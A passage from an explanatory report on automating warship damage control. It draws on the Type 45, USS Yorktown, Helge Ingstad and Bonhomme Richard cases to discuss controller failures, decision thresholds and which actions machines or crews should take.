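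Some vital pumps are less obvious. Helge Ingstad's two electric pumps for gear lubricating oil had no power until about two minutes after the collision, and the low oil pressure triggered an emergency stop of the 4,500-kilowatt port main engine. Designers can include these dependencies in the restoration model, just as the example requires chilled water for the radar.

### Switching back and forth

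A loose sensor wire can make a cable appear healthy one moment and broken the next. If the reading for the chilled water cable changes every five seconds and the program recalculates each time, it switches between the radar plan and the propulsion plan twelve times a minute. Heating depends on the square of the current, so a motor that draws three times its normal current while starting heats its windings at about nine times the normal rate. Repeated starts can trip or burn out a motor that the hit left undamaged. A radar that takes minutes to restart would not become usable while the switching continued.

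The usual remedy is to make it easier to remove a cable from service than to return it. The program might mark the cable as failed after one bad reading, but require 60 seconds of unbroken good readings before using it again. A cable whose reading changes every five seconds would never qualify, so the ship would settle on the propulsion plan. If the cable is healthy and only the sensor is faulty, the ship needlessly loses 8 points until somebody checks. For a fire main or a busbar, where one spurious reading could cut off many users, designers may want the program to wait for two or three bad readings before isolating anything.

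The same trouble can occur with good data when two plans are nearly equal. With the radar's weight at 7, the radar and propulsion plans tie, so a small change in available power or priority could change which plan the program chooses. A program can avoid this by switching only when the new plan is better by a set margin. Engineers can also limit the number of switching operations, for instance to three in ten minutes, after which a person has to approve the next. The limit should not apply to a breaker opening to clear a fault.

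### Two controllers, each correct by its own goal

Controllers can work against each other even when every reading is accurate. Suppose the radar plan is running at 4.5 MW and fire main pressure drops because a second hose team has opened a hydrant. The fire main controller starts a third pump, which needs 0.5 MW. That would bring the load to exactly 5 MW, but the motor briefly draws 1.5 MW as it starts, so demand reaches 6 MW. The power controller prevents a blackout by shedding the load that connected last, which is the pump. Pressure drops again, the fire main controller restarts the pump, and the cycle repeats.

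Raising the fire main pressure and preventing an overload are both correct actions. To break the cycle, the fire main controller can request 1.5 MW before it starts the motor. The power controller then either frees the power, perhaps by pausing the radar, or denies the request and displays the denial to the crew. This requires someone to rank the two goals before the ship goes to sea.

### Overloading what survives

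Rerouting concentrates power on fewer cables and generators. Suppose the program's records list two healthy cables to the forward part of the ship, each rated at 3 MW, and the program sends 4.5 MW through them. If one is actually broken, the other carries all 4.5 MW, which is 50% above its rating. Its breaker opens, and the forward part of the ship loses all power. The program can detect the error without overloading either cable by connecting 1 MW of load first and measuring the current in each. Two similar healthy cables would each carry about half the current, while a broken one would carry none.

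The Type 45 destroyers, whose propellers share a single electrical network with everything else on board, had a related problem with their generators. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), company witnesses explained the power failures. Tomas Leahy of Rolls-Royce, which supplied the WR-21 gas turbine, said the turbine was rated at 21 MW but could not deliver that much in very hot conditions, because hot air is less dense. The electrical system had no signal that the limit had fallen, so it kept demanding 21 MW. The generator slowed down and the frequency dropped until the under-frequency protection opened the breaker, cutting most of the ship's power at once.

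The two diesel generators could deliver only 2 MW each. John Hudson of BAE Systems, which built the ships, told the committee that this was too little to drive the ship and supply its other systems, so losing the turbine led to total electrical failure.

The crew would have little time to act. Suppose the hot turbine can deliver 19 MW, 2 MW less than the load, and its generator is rated at 25 MVA with an inertia constant of 2 seconds. By the swing equation, the frequency falls at 60 × 2/(2 × 2 × 25) = 1.2 Hz per second and reaches 57 Hz in 2.5 seconds. Cutting propulsion by 2 MW would prevent this. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so if nearly all of the load is propulsion, the cut would reduce the ship's speed by about 3 per cent.

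Hudson said that the design was meant to degrade gracefully above its temperature limit. UK Defence Journal's *What is the status of the Type 45 destroyer engine repairs* reports that Admiral Philip Jones, then head of the Royal Navy, used the same phrase about the turbines. The turbine's output may well have declined gradually, but the demand on it did not fall with it. Leahy described ships plunged into darkness. None of the witnesses said what warning the crew had or whether the crew could have reduced the load by hand.

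The witnesses also disagreed about the main cause. Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, blamed the design of the turbine's intercooler unit. Leahy argued that any gas turbine would have tripped in those circumstances and pointed to the wider system, but Andrew McKeran of General Electric said that system was probably sound. Hudson attributed the failures to the turbine, the electric drives and the way the shipbuilders had combined them, and said condensation inside the drive units had caused separate electrical failures. The companies had a commercial interest in the answer. The hot-turbine sequence is well explained but cannot account for every blackout, and the evidence does not include a count of failures by cause.

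The repair programme addresses several of these causes. Hudson listed changes to the turbine, drives, cooling and platform management system, along with more diesel generating capacity so that the ship would keep more power if it lost a turbine. According to Janes, HMS Dauntless was the first of the class to complete the power upgrade. The plan was to convert all six ships by the mid-2020s.

### One bad number on USS Yorktown

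Backup equipment works best when the main and backup units fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three controllers has a 1 per cent chance of failing during an incident. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If a tenth of each controller's failures come from a fault that all three share, such as a bug in identical software, the chance rises to about one in a thousand.

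The US Navy used Yorktown to test its Smart Ship programme, which aimed to reduce crews by installing networked commercial computers. On 21 September 1997 the ship lost propulsion off Cape Charles, Virginia. Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) reported that the Navy's chief information officer had opened an inquiry that year, but the inquiry's findings do not appear to be public. Most of what is known comes from a Navy memo and interviews in the trade press.

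Commander Eric Sweigard, the ship's captain, said in Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998) that a fuel valve was closed but the machinery control system did not show it as closed. A petty officer tried to correct this by entering a zero in the database. Vice Admiral Henry Giffin wrote in a memo that the computers could not divide by zero. Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998) reported that the database overflowed and crashed every console and remote terminal on the engineering network. There were 27 of these terminals, and without them the crew could not control the engines.

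Two months earlier, *COTS guides design of USS Yorktown Smart Ship damage-control system* (Dizard, 1997) had reported that the ship's systems could keep working with one or more workstations disabled. Spare workstations protect against a fire in one compartment, but not against a bad number that crashes them all. The damage control system ran on the same fibre-optic network and had replaced the sailors who relayed reports by telephone. The published accounts do not establish whether its displays also failed. If a crash had happened during a fire, the crew might have lost both propulsion and their shared picture of the damage.

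Several points remain in dispute:

- **How long it lasted.** Fleet officials put the loss of propulsion at about 2 hours 45 minutes and said the ship returned under its own power. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who worked for the fleet, said that it had to be towed and needed two days of repairs.
- **Windows NT.** DiGiorgio blamed the operating system. Ron Redman, a Navy programme official, also said that it had caused shutdowns aboard. CAE, which made the machinery control system, said that it played no part in this one.
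- **Human error.** This was the Navy's explanation. But Commander Richard Rushton, an earlier captain, said in Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) that the installers had deliberately left out the usual checks on data entry until the work was complete. A CAE manager added that the ship went to sea without the company's normal formal testing and software certification.

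"Human error" is a weak explanation for the crash, because the software accepted a zero it could not process, and the sailor who entered it was trying to correct a false reading from the same system. The software could have prevented the crash by rejecting the zero, or by keeping the last valid value and raising an alarm.

Sweigard's crew learned to restore the system by changing the zero to any other number, but that works only for this fault. Separating the networks and giving a few vital functions a second controller with different software protects against more faults, although two teams working from the same flawed specification can still make the same mistake. The Navy later planned to keep the older copper data loop on this class of cruiser and drop at least one of the new fibre-optic networks, according to Walsh (2001), in *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the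 'Smart Ship'*, though the reason officials gave was that the ships did not send enough data to need fibre.

### Severed control cables on Helge Ingstad

At 04:01 on 8 November 2018, the tanker Sola TS collided with the frigate Helge Ingstad, tearing open 46 metres of its starboard side and cutting cables, which disabled parts of its control network. The ship blacked out for about 10 seconds, and undamaged equipment had normal power again after about 70 seconds. Some systems restarted automatically and the crew reset others, but control of the ship did not recover as well as power did.

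| Equipment | What happened | What the crew could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Port engine | Stopped automatically when gear oil pressure failed; the platform management system then set the propeller blades to zero thrust | The control room's display showed an emergency stop; the bridge's throttle had no effect |
| Starboard propeller | Lost its link to the platform management system, so the blades stayed at 89 per cent ahead | The control room's display showed that automatic blade control had failed; the bridge's throttle had no effect |
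| Rudders | Three of four pumps were running again 73 seconds after the collision, and the rudders moved | The helmsman thought the indicators had failed and noticed no change of course |
| Bilge valves | Remote control returned in most machinery rooms, but not fully in two after ones | Valve symbols flashed on the control room's panel |

The starboard engine kept pushing the ship towards the shore at about 5 knots, and the ship ran aground ten minutes after the collision. The control room had much of the information the bridge needed, but the two could not contact each other. The main intercom had no backup power and lost its channel settings in the blackout. A sailor in the steering gear room tried to report that the gear looked undamaged, but nobody on the bridge received the message.

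The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority did not determine what directly caused the port propeller's blades to move from zero to 90 per cent astern about six minutes after the collision, when the backup control came on. The bridge crew tried the emergency stop, but the system log has no record of it, perhaps because the cables were cut. The Norwegian military also classified some technical details, which limits what outsiders can check.

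The failed controls contributed to the grounding, but the investigators calculated that the ship would have sunk even without it, because the crew left doors, hatches and other openings unsecured when they evacuated. The investigators also found that the bilge system could not have handled the flooding indefinitely.

Opening one valve still made the pumping worse. About three minutes after the grounding, an operator opened a suction valve in the bow thruster room, and it stayed open for 24 minutes. During that time the eductors, which use a jet of seawater to suck out floodwater, could not create a vacuum in two other forward rooms, although they had water to drive them. If suction drops just after a valve opens, a program could alert the operator and propose closing the valve.

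### Default positions and local control

Designers have to choose what each piece of equipment does when its control signal stops. Every choice is wrong in some situation.

| Equipment | Possible default | Reason for it | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire main valve | Stay as it is | Hose teams keep their water | A broken pipe goes on flooding a compartment |
| Ventilation damper | Close | Slows the spread of smoke | People or engines inside need air |
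| Breaker feeding a damaged area | Open | Keeps current out of broken cables | A pump that was clearing the flood stops |
| Propeller blades | Hold the last setting | The ship keeps moving under attack | The ship is heading for the shore |

A timed default might suit propellers better. The blades could hold their last setting for a minute while the crew try to restore contact, then move to zero thrust unless somebody intervenes. On Helge Ingstad, this would have removed the forward thrust about nine minutes before the grounding, if the controller and hydraulics beside the propeller shaft still worked. A ship that stopped by itself in battle could be an easy target, so the crew would need a way to switch the timer off beforehand.

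Local control lets a sailor operate equipment from a panel beside it, without the shipwide network. Helge Ingstad had local panels for its engines and propellers, but the one that controlled only the propeller blades was in the after generator room, which was flooding. On Stark, fire kept the crew from a hand-operated valve. A second panel in another compartment, with its own cable route and power supply, would help. The person at the panel must also receive orders. Eight minutes after Helge Ingstad's collision, the bridge ordered full astern over the loudspeakers, but the sailor at the propulsion console did not receive the message.

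A smart valve can operate without a panel or an order, but it still needs a working sensor and enough stored energy to move. It can also cut off a hose team's water, just as a central controller can.

### Falsified sensor data

An attacker could cause many of the same errors by feeding a control system false data, although none of these three cases involved an attack. Battle damage tends to produce missing, erratic or contradictory readings, but an attacker could make false readings look normal and agree with each other. Checking for strange values is therefore not enough.

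A stronger defence is to compare measurements that are physically related but sent by separate routes. For example, the power leaving the generators must equal the power reaching the loads plus losses. If the network reports 3 MW of load while an independent meter at the generator shows 4.5 MW, some of the data is wrong, and the program should not connect anything more until someone finds out why. These checks also catch accidental faults, which are probably more common than attacks.

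Other defences limit who can send data and what the data can do. Controllers can require proof of a message's origin, although this does not help if the attacker controls the genuine sensor. Navies can keep machinery networks apart from office and maintenance computers, and log every change to a setting. Protective relays and interlocks with no network connection can block a dangerous command wherever it comes from. Range checks like the one missing on Yorktown work against both mistakes and attacks.

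Strict checks on sensor data can also reject accurate readings. After a hit, a genuine sensor may be unable to authenticate itself, and real damage can produce readings that look impossible. A controller that rejects data should therefore alert the crew, stop making new changes that depend on those readings, and leave the fast protective relays running. A crew member can then compare the reading on the screen with a gauge beside the equipment.

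## Which decisions the system can take alone

Mistakenly spraying water mist in an empty office wets the furniture, but mistakenly sealing a hatch may kill the people behind it. Designers can set authority levels more consistently if they ask the same questions about every action.

### Five questions about each action

| Question | Favours automatic action | Favours a person |
|---|---|---|
| How soon does the harm become irreversible? | An arc can wreck a switchboard in a quarter of a second | A slow leak is filling an empty storeroom |
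| Can the crew undo the action? | A valve can reopen in seconds | Gas has already filled the compartment |
| Could people be in the space? | The space is a locked cable duct | A hose team may be inside |
| How good is the evidence? | Two kinds of sensor on separate cables agree | One sensor has gone silent |
| Does the choice trade fighting ability against survival? | The action only cools a bulkhead | The action switches off the radar to run pumps |

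The need to act quickly can conflict with the need to keep the ship able to fight. A fire next to a missile magazine leaves little time, which favours sprinkling the missiles automatically, but soaking them may leave the ship with no usable missiles.

Sensors help answer the first four questions but not the last, because the right trade-off depends on what the captain is trying to do. The captain can set priorities before the battle, as the operators did in the 2001 wartime tests when they set the supervisory system to keep the ship able to fight. Those priorities may be wrong ten minutes after a hit, so the captain also needs a quick way to change them.

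### Weighing a false action against a delay

Let *p* be the probability that the damage is real. Let *F* be the cost of acting when there is no damage, and *D* the extra harm from waiting for a person when there is. If the system acts at once, it pays *F* only when the damage is not real, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it waits, the expected cost is *pD*. Acting is better when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *D*).

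The costs below are illustrative, with *D* fixed at 20 for every action.

| Action | Cost of a false action, *F* | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Spray water mist in a compartment | 1 | 0.05 |
| Close fire main valves around a suspected break | 5 | 0.20 |
| Cut power to a compartment | 20 | 0.50 |
| Seal an occupied space | 500 | 0.96 |

In the earlier example of a silent sensor, the chance of fire was 0.73 near the predicted impact and 0.09 far from it. Under these thresholds, the system should spray mist in both compartments and seal neither. The 2001 system was similar. According to Williams and colleagues, if it lost sensor data from neighbouring compartments, it switched the mist there to boundary-cooling mode.

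High confidence thresholds are hard to verify. If a program gives a 0.97 chance of fire, about 3 in 100 such alarms should be false. Engineers would need hundreds of these alarms to distinguish that rate from 10 in 100, and no navy has data from hundreds of missile hits.

The formula can also produce decisions that few captains would accept. If the fire threatens a magazine and *D* is 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold for sealing an occupied space falls to 0.20. The system would then trap people even when there was a four in five chance that there was no fire. A designer can prevent this by requiring a person to confirm that the space is empty, but the magazine may explode while somebody is checking. An officer should decide, either in advance or at the time, whether to seal the space without checking, because doing so puts some of the crew at risk to protect the rest.

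### When a quick check is better

The comparison so far has assumed that the system either acts or waits for someone to inspect the space. Often the crew can check faster by looking at a camera or telephoning the compartment. Suppose this check takes half a minute, always gives the right answer, and adds 2 to the harm if the damage is real. The best choice in each row is the one with the lowest expected harm.

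| Action and probability of fire | Act at once | Quick check first | Wait for an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal an occupied space, 0.97 | 15 | 1.9 | 19.4 |
| Spray water mist, 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 19.4 |
| Spray water mist, 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 |

A 0.97 probability of fire exceeds the 0.96 threshold for sealing the space, but sealing it at once carries about eight times the expected harm of checking first. When a check is available, the threshold becomes *F* divided by the sum of *F* and the harm from checking first, which gives 0.996 for sealing the space and 0.33 for water mist. The system can therefore still spray at once on a strong suspicion of fire, but should check first on a weak one.

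In most of the 2001 peacetime tests, the supervisory system brought up a camera picture of the compartment when the fire probability reached 0.60, well before the alarm at 0.85. According to Williams and colleagues, the picture sometimes showed that the detector was wrong. If smoke blocks the camera's view, though, checking the picture only adds delay.

A veto period works as a check only if somebody reviews the proposal before it ends. If six proposals arrive in a minute, each with a ten-second window, an officer who judges them one at a time can do nothing else. Any proposal the officer misses goes ahead as if a person had agreed to it. Designers should therefore reserve this level for a few actions with a moderate *F*, and let minor, reversible ones proceed without a prompt.

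### What the 2001 trials left to people

The DC-ARM trials are the best public example of a working division of authority.

| Task in the 2001 wartime tests | Who started it | Time after the hit |
|---|---|---|
| Set fire boundaries with water mist | Supervisory system | About 25 seconds |
| Isolate a broken fire main | Supervisory system | A little over a minute from the break |
| Set fire boundaries with hoses | Officer, on the system's recommendation | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
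| Start smoke extraction | Officer, on a recommendation or a request from the scene | 7 to 8 minutes in one test |
| Send teams to attack the fire | Officer, on the system's recommendation | 17 to 18 minutes in two tests |

For attacking the fire, the system recommended cooling the burning spaces from the compartment above before anyone went in, then suggested a way in. If every door was jammed or too damaged to use, it recommended cutting a way in. The officer still had to judge whether a team was rested, equipped and in the right place, and the system had little data on any of that.

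The five questions do not fully explain why smoke extraction stayed with the officer. The fans are easy to switch off, and in the test with the published time the officer started them within 15 seconds of the request, before any smoke had reached the passageways. Williams and colleagues recommended developing automatic smoke control, and the smoke meters were still laboratory instruments, so the equipment may not have been ready. If so, we should not treat the 2001 split as a permanent boundary between human and automatic work.

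The last wartime test shows how easily the crew could override the mist. Investigators in the engineering storeroom asked the control room to stop the spray so they could work, and it stopped within about eight seconds. The officer turned it back on a minute and a half later. A false spray is a nuisance to people in the room, but they would have no time to ask the control room to stop a false release of suffocating gas.

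In a real attack, sailors may be trapped in compartments that the display shows as fully burning. The trials did not test this case, which is the hardest, because the researchers assumed that nobody in the wrecked compartments had survived. No automatic action could therefore endanger a survivor there, and nobody had to search for one.

The supervisory system also locked up in some tests. During a lock-up, a person or local equipment has to take over every task that depends on the system. The smart valves could still isolate a broken main because the team had installed the valves' own logic as a backup, but the published accounts describe no equivalent backup for the water mist.

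### How much to take away from the crew

L3 MAPPS, which makes ship control systems, has argued for removing people from these decisions altogether. Its 2018 paper *Impact of Flinch Technology on Damage Control and Survivability* (Sahie-Pour and Berenbaum) applies the idea to chilled water systems. Each smart valve compares the pressure on its two sides, identifies a rupture about a second after the fault appears, and closes without an order. The valves then reroute the water around the break.

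Their argument is based on a simulated ship. If nobody isolates a broken pipe, the expansion tank (a reserve that keeps the system full) drains in three minutes, and vital equipment probably suffers damage within five. Recovery typically takes at least 20 minutes, or more than 90 if the tank has emptied. The company claims that its valves isolate the break and restore the flow in under three minutes, compared with more than 30 when a person makes the decisions.

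A vendor has an interest in such figures, and the paper does not support them with a trial on a damaged ship. It is still believable that automatic isolation is much faster, because in the Shadwell trials it isolated a real fire main many times faster than people did by hand. The Dutch naval officer Frans Geertsma also expected a chilled water system to drain before a crew could find the break. The argument for letting the system act alone is strongest for closing the first valves, which is urgent and easy to undo. It is weaker for choosing which equipment gets the remaining water, and the company itself offers an alternative for that decision. Sahie-Pour and Berenbaum write that some customers may want the system to shut all the valves and let an operator decide which to reopen.

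The Dutch navy started from the crew's workload. Geertsma's *Integration of Battle Damage Repair management in an Integrated Mission Management System*, another 2018 paper, describes sailors searching the whole ship for about ten minutes after a hit, recording defects on laminated cards and passing on the results by voice. The captain generally learned what still worked 10 to 30 minutes later. Geertsma wanted software to do most of the collecting and sorting so that people had more time to set priorities.

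By 2018 the navy had several tools at different stages:

- **Electronic Incident Board.** This shared digital plot of fires and floods had replaced the paper one on most of the fleet. It spreads information but moves no equipment.
- **Digital repair tool.** A ship's crew had tested a prototype in a standard battle damage exercise and found the picture much clearer than on paper.
- **Automated Decision System.** The navy installed this on its offshore patrol vessels in early 2018. It isolates and reconfigures equipment after a defect, then advises the crew on what to do next.
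- **DINCS.** These software agents find and isolate breaks in systems such as chilled water and send the flow another way. The navy included them in a demonstration ashore in October 2017.

The Automated Decision System acts before it advises, so it is more than a support tool. Geertsma warned of an "automation gap". If a navy automates only part of a process, sailors may have to copy information between the new program and the old paper system, which increases their workload.

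Shephard Media's *Dstl to fund AI in warship damage control research programme* (2020) reports that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory awarded £1 million to Frazer-Nash, Decision Lab and Survivability under its Intelligent Ship project. The companies were to study how AI could reduce information overload and improve firefighting and damage control strategies. Frazer-Nash emphasised that AI could analyse data on the ship's systems faster than people can. The announcement describes AI that helps the crew and does not mention letting it control valves or breakers.

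### Doubts about small crews

Williams and colleagues concluded that 45 people with DC-ARM equipment could do the damage control work of 105 on a destroyer. But only 24 of the 45 took part in the trials, and the team warned that the navy would need more people unless it also automated the isolation of other mechanical and electrical systems. De la Garza defines a major conflagration as damage so severe that the entire crew must fight it, and the destroyer planned for a crew of 95 would have few people to do so.

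Cutting the crew does not by itself justify giving the system more authority, because it can raise both *D* and *F*, which move the threshold in opposite directions. An action with *F* at 5 and *D* at 20 has a threshold of 0.20. If the smaller crew takes longer to respond and *D* rises to 40, the threshold falls to 0.11, so the system should act on weaker evidence. But fewer people are also available to correct a false action. If that doubles *F* to 10, the threshold returns to 0.20.

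In *Will Robots Save The Ship?*, Manley (2024) asks whether fixed systems such as water mist will work when needed, and whether they will work too well. Manley is a naval architect who works on survivability for the UK Ministry of Defence, but he was giving his own views.

Manley proposes using robots to fight fires and floods in place of sailors. They would begin under remote control, then act with an officer's approval, and only later act alone. The Royal Navy has spent more than £200 million on remote minehunting, largely to keep people out of minefields, and Manley asks why the same reasoning should not apply to burning compartments. In his slides, he acknowledges the objections that such robots are expensive, fragile and unproven. Introducing them in stages would at least let a navy record how often officers reject the robots' proposals before it removes the approval step.

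### An authority level for each action

The table applies the five questions to common actions on a crewed warship. Some assignments are based on a source, which means that someone has used or described that arrangement, though it may not be the safest one. The rest are inferences.

| Action | Authority level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open a breaker to clear a short circuit | Act and report | Source: relays on US destroyers, described by Orji and colleagues |
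| Shed load after a generator trips | Act and report | Inference: a person has a fraction of a second |
| Spray water mist on a fire or its boundaries | Act and report | Source: Williams and colleagues |
| Close valves around a large fire main break | Act and report | Source: Williams and colleagues |
| Isolate a defect and reconfigure the affected system | Act and report | Source: Geertsma, for Dutch patrol vessels |
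| Close valves because of a small, unexplained flow | Recommend | Inference: it may be a hose |
| Stop ventilation to a burning compartment | Act unless vetoed | Inference: easy to undo, but people inside may need air |
| Cut all power to a burning compartment | Act unless vetoed | Inference: a vital pump may be inside |
| Restore power to a damaged area | Act unless vetoed, after testing the cables | Inference: a live cable can start a fire |
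| Start smoke extraction | Recommend | Source: Williams and colleagues |
| Send people to fight a fire | Recommend | Source: Williams and colleagues |
| Sprinkle a magazine that is heating up | Act unless vetoed | Inference: an explosion could destroy the ship, but the crew may need the missiles |
| Seal a space or fill it with suffocating gas | Recommend, until a person confirms that it is empty | Inference: a mistake can kill |
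| Switch off a radar or propulsion to save power for hours | Recommend | Inference: it trades fighting ability against survival |

The level can change with circumstances. Cutting power to a compartment could move up to "act and report" once everyone has left and no vital pump depends on the supply. Closing fire main valves could move down to "recommend" while a hose team is drawing water from that section. Each change depends on information that can be wrong, such as who is in the compartment. If the system no longer has reliable data on where people are, it should treat the compartment as occupied.

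### Ships with nobody aboard

Removing the crew reduces the harm from a false action more than any better sensor could, because if nobody can be inside, wrongly sealing a compartment can at worst damage equipment. With *F* at 5 instead of 500, and *D* still at 20, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.20.

In *Fire Fighting Systems for Autonomous Vessels*, a 2023 paper from the engineering consultancy BMT, Glockling and Savage examine what designers could do with that freedom. They point out that people need at least 15 per cent oxygen in the air, while fires typically need about 12. An uncrewed ship could keep its compartments below 12 per cent all the time, which would prevent most fires from starting. It could also use carbon dioxide, which takes up half the storage space of competing inert gases but is lethal to people at the concentrations needed to put out a fire.

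These measures become dangerous again when maintenance workers come aboard, so Glockling and Savage call for access controls on larger vessels. Before going back to its uncrewed settings, the system would need a reliable way to confirm that everyone had left.

Removing the crew also removes the inspectors. According to Glockling and Savage, sailors currently detect and put out most fires aboard ship. They can also improvise when damage does not match any case the designers considered. Without a crew, nobody can feel whether a door is hot or damp down a mattress that smoulders for days, so the automatic system has to put the fire out completely and then confirm it is out.

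Glockling and Savage therefore want an uncrewed ship to have better information before it acts than crewed ships have now. Optical fibre, one option, could cover every bulkhead and cable tray, measuring temperature at every metre along 20 kilometres of cable. They also suggest fixed ultrasonic devices to detect holes in a compartment's boundaries. The ship could also act before a fire begins, for example by shutting down a machine with a hot bearing and starting its spare. They say 90 per cent of electrical fires stop once the power is off.

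A remote operator could veto some actions, but only while the radio link works. If the link fails, the system carries out "act unless vetoed" actions with nobody able to object or receive a report, and it never carries out "recommend" actions because nobody can approve them. Designers have to choose in advance which level each action switches to when the link is lost. An uncrewed ship might flood a burning engine room with fire-suppressing gas as soon as it loses contact, but not dump its fuel, which could harm other people.

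### The button on USS Bonhomme Richard

The case for leaving activation to people depends on them acting when they should. The amphibious assault ship USS Bonhomme Richard caught fire on 12 July 2020 during maintenance in port at San Diego. According to Task & Purpose, the fire burned for five days and spread to 11 of the ship's 14 levels. The U.S. Navy classed the ship as a total loss.

The fire started in the lower vehicle storage area, which had a fixed foam system that a crew member could have activated by pressing a button. According to the navy's investigation, as quoted by 19FortyFive, nobody interviewed had considered pressing the button or knew where it was and what it did. The crew hardly discussed the system until more than two hours after the fire began. The system was in poor condition, but the investigators concluded that it would still have delivered foam near the seat of the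 fire and slowed the fire's growth.

Other parts of the response also failed. The Hill's *Sailors didn't know what to do in USS Bonhomme Richard fire* reports that firefighters put no water on the fire for two hours, and that the crew had failed to apply firefighting agent in 14 consecutive drills. According to The Maritime Executive, no one heard Damage Control Central over the ship's loudspeakers before the fire forced its staff to leave.

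These facts change the estimate of *D*. Suppose a false release of foam does 10 units of harm, because it ruins some equipment and takes days to clean up. If a trained crew would press the button within a few minutes, *D* might be 20 and the threshold 0.33. If the crew will not press it at all and the ship may burn out, *D* might be 1,000 and the threshold 0.01. A designer who takes the response time from the manual would set the threshold at 0.33, but the 14 failed drills pointed to 0.01. Designers should base *D* on how crews perform in drills, and revise it when performance gets worse.

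Automatic foam release might have helped, but it would have addressed only some of the causes. The Maritime Executive attributes the failure to use the foam partly to poor maintenance, which can disable an automatic system as easily as a manual one. During a refit, workers may also disconnect detectors or switch off automatic release so that welding doesn't trigger it. The U.S. Navy identified four groups of causes: the ship's condition, crew training, coordination with firefighters ashore, and oversight by commanders.

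"Act unless vetoed" fits the case better than either extreme. The system could sound an alarm, show a camera picture, and release foam after five minutes unless somebody on the scene stopped it. That would give workers time to leave and the crew time to reject a false alarm, but foam would not be delayed for two hours because nobody had made a decision. One disaster is not enough to establish how often this would help. Correct decisions not to release foam rarely make the news, so famous fires tend to make automatic release look better than it is.

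### What is at sea in 2026

The best-documented use of AI on a US warship is for maintenance. The War Zone's *Destroyer Has Become First U.S. Navy Ship To Deploy Artificial Intelligence System* reports that USS Fitzgerald sailed with Enterprise Remote Monitoring Version 4. It was the first AI system on a deployed US warship to be a program of record, meaning it has its own place in the defence budget. It belongs to a wider Pentagon effort that uses machine learning partly to predict which equipment will need repair. Report's *Destroyer becomes first US Navy ship to deploy artificial intelligence system* (2025) covered the deployment on 30 January 2025.

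A system like Fitzgerald's might warn that a fire pump's bearing is wearing out. If the warning is wrong, a sailor wastes an hour inspecting a healthy pump. A program that controls the pump could make the same mistake and stop it, leaving a hose team without water. Fitzgerald's system is therefore evidence that the US Navy will use machine learning at sea, but not that it trusts such a program to run equipment after a hit.

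| System | Status | Kind of program | Authority over equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault relays | In service on US destroyers | Fixed logic | Open breakers |
| Automated Decision System | On Dutch patrol vessels from early 2018 | Probably fixed logic | Isolates and reconfigures |
| Enterprise Remote Monitoring Version 4 | On USS Fitzgerald by January 2025 | Machine learning | None reported |
| Learned policies for restoring power | Simulation | Reinforcement learning | None on a real ship |

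As of October 2026, no public account appears to describe a warship at sea on which a machine-learning program can open valves or close breakers after damage. One could exist, because navies keep many details of their control systems secret. In public accounts, the programs with direct authority mostly follow rules that engineers wrote, while the one that learns from data gives advice.

That separation could weaken without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose engineers connect the maintenance forecasts to the program that restores power after a hit, and that program leaves out any pump with a high predicted chance of failure. The forecast would then affect which compartments get water, even though the navy had approved it only as advice.

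## Testing before service and auditing afterwards

Each new use of a program needs its own safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use. Approval to give advice, for example, does not show that a program can safely move a valve. Before a controller may close fire main valves without an operator's approval after a large break, the navy needs evidence that the controller rarely mistakes a hose in use for a break, that it still works with a third of its gauges missing, and that a sailor can reopen the valve by hand. If tests disprove any of these claims, the navy can lower the controller's authority level to "recommend" until engineers fix the fault.

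*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence programmes, organises evidence around explicit claims of this kind and keeps the argument up to date while the system is in service. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict on the same safety case, but objective criteria are hard to find. Suppliers may also want to hide the inner parts of their argument to protect trade secrets. If a valve maker hides how its valve detects a rupture, the navy cannot check whether the valve and the central controller depend on the same sensor.

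### Listing what could go wrong

Hazard analysis comes first because engineers use it to decide what to test for. Guidance from the US Department of Defense (2023) lists general ways software fails. The examples apply these failures to damage control.

| Software failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Takes an irreversible action | Fills an occupied compartment with carbon dioxide |
| Acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Starts the radar before its chilled water |
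| Acts in the wrong state | Closes real valves in response to readings from a drill |
| Does not act when commanded | Leaves the water mist off after the officer orders it |
| Does not detect a fault | Keeps ordering mist from disabled nozzles, as in the last 2001 wartime test |

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, ranks the remedies for a hazard from best to worst: designing it out, changing the design to make it less likely or less severe, adding protective devices, adding warnings, and using procedures and training. For a hose that might lose its water, a separate supply removes the hazard, an interlock that holds the valve open is a protective device, and an alarm at the nozzle is a warning. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill, but the foam button on USS Bonhomme Richard had no other safeguard.

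The analysis covers only the failures that somebody thinks of, and the system can still lack a safeguard against a familiar one, such as the zero entered on USS Yorktown.

### From simulated hits to running at sea

Each kind of test adds some realism, and most of them allow fewer repetitions than the one before.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated damage | How often the controller errs over thousands of modelled hits | Whether real blast and fire behave like the model |
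| Real controller, simulated ship | Delays, crashes and responses to bad data | Whether real valves move and real cables carry the load |
| Full-scale fire trial | The effects of real heat, smoke, water and people | Rare errors, or the effects of a real warhead |
| Shock trial | Whether equipment survives a nearby underwater explosion | The response to a hole, a fire or cut cables |
| Running at sea without authority | False proposals in ordinary service | The response to a hit, unless one happens |

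Simulations can make a design look better than it is. *Quantitative Assessment of Manned Damage Control Performance* (Hoover, Farley and colleagues, 2009) described how US analysts at the time judged whether a ship would recover. They could model the direct damage from thousands of hits, but worked out the spread of fire and the crew's response for only a few, largely by hand. Experts used rules of thumb that they did not always write down, and the models left out lost messages and bad decisions. Hoover and colleagues concluded that this practically guaranteed the crew would always "win".

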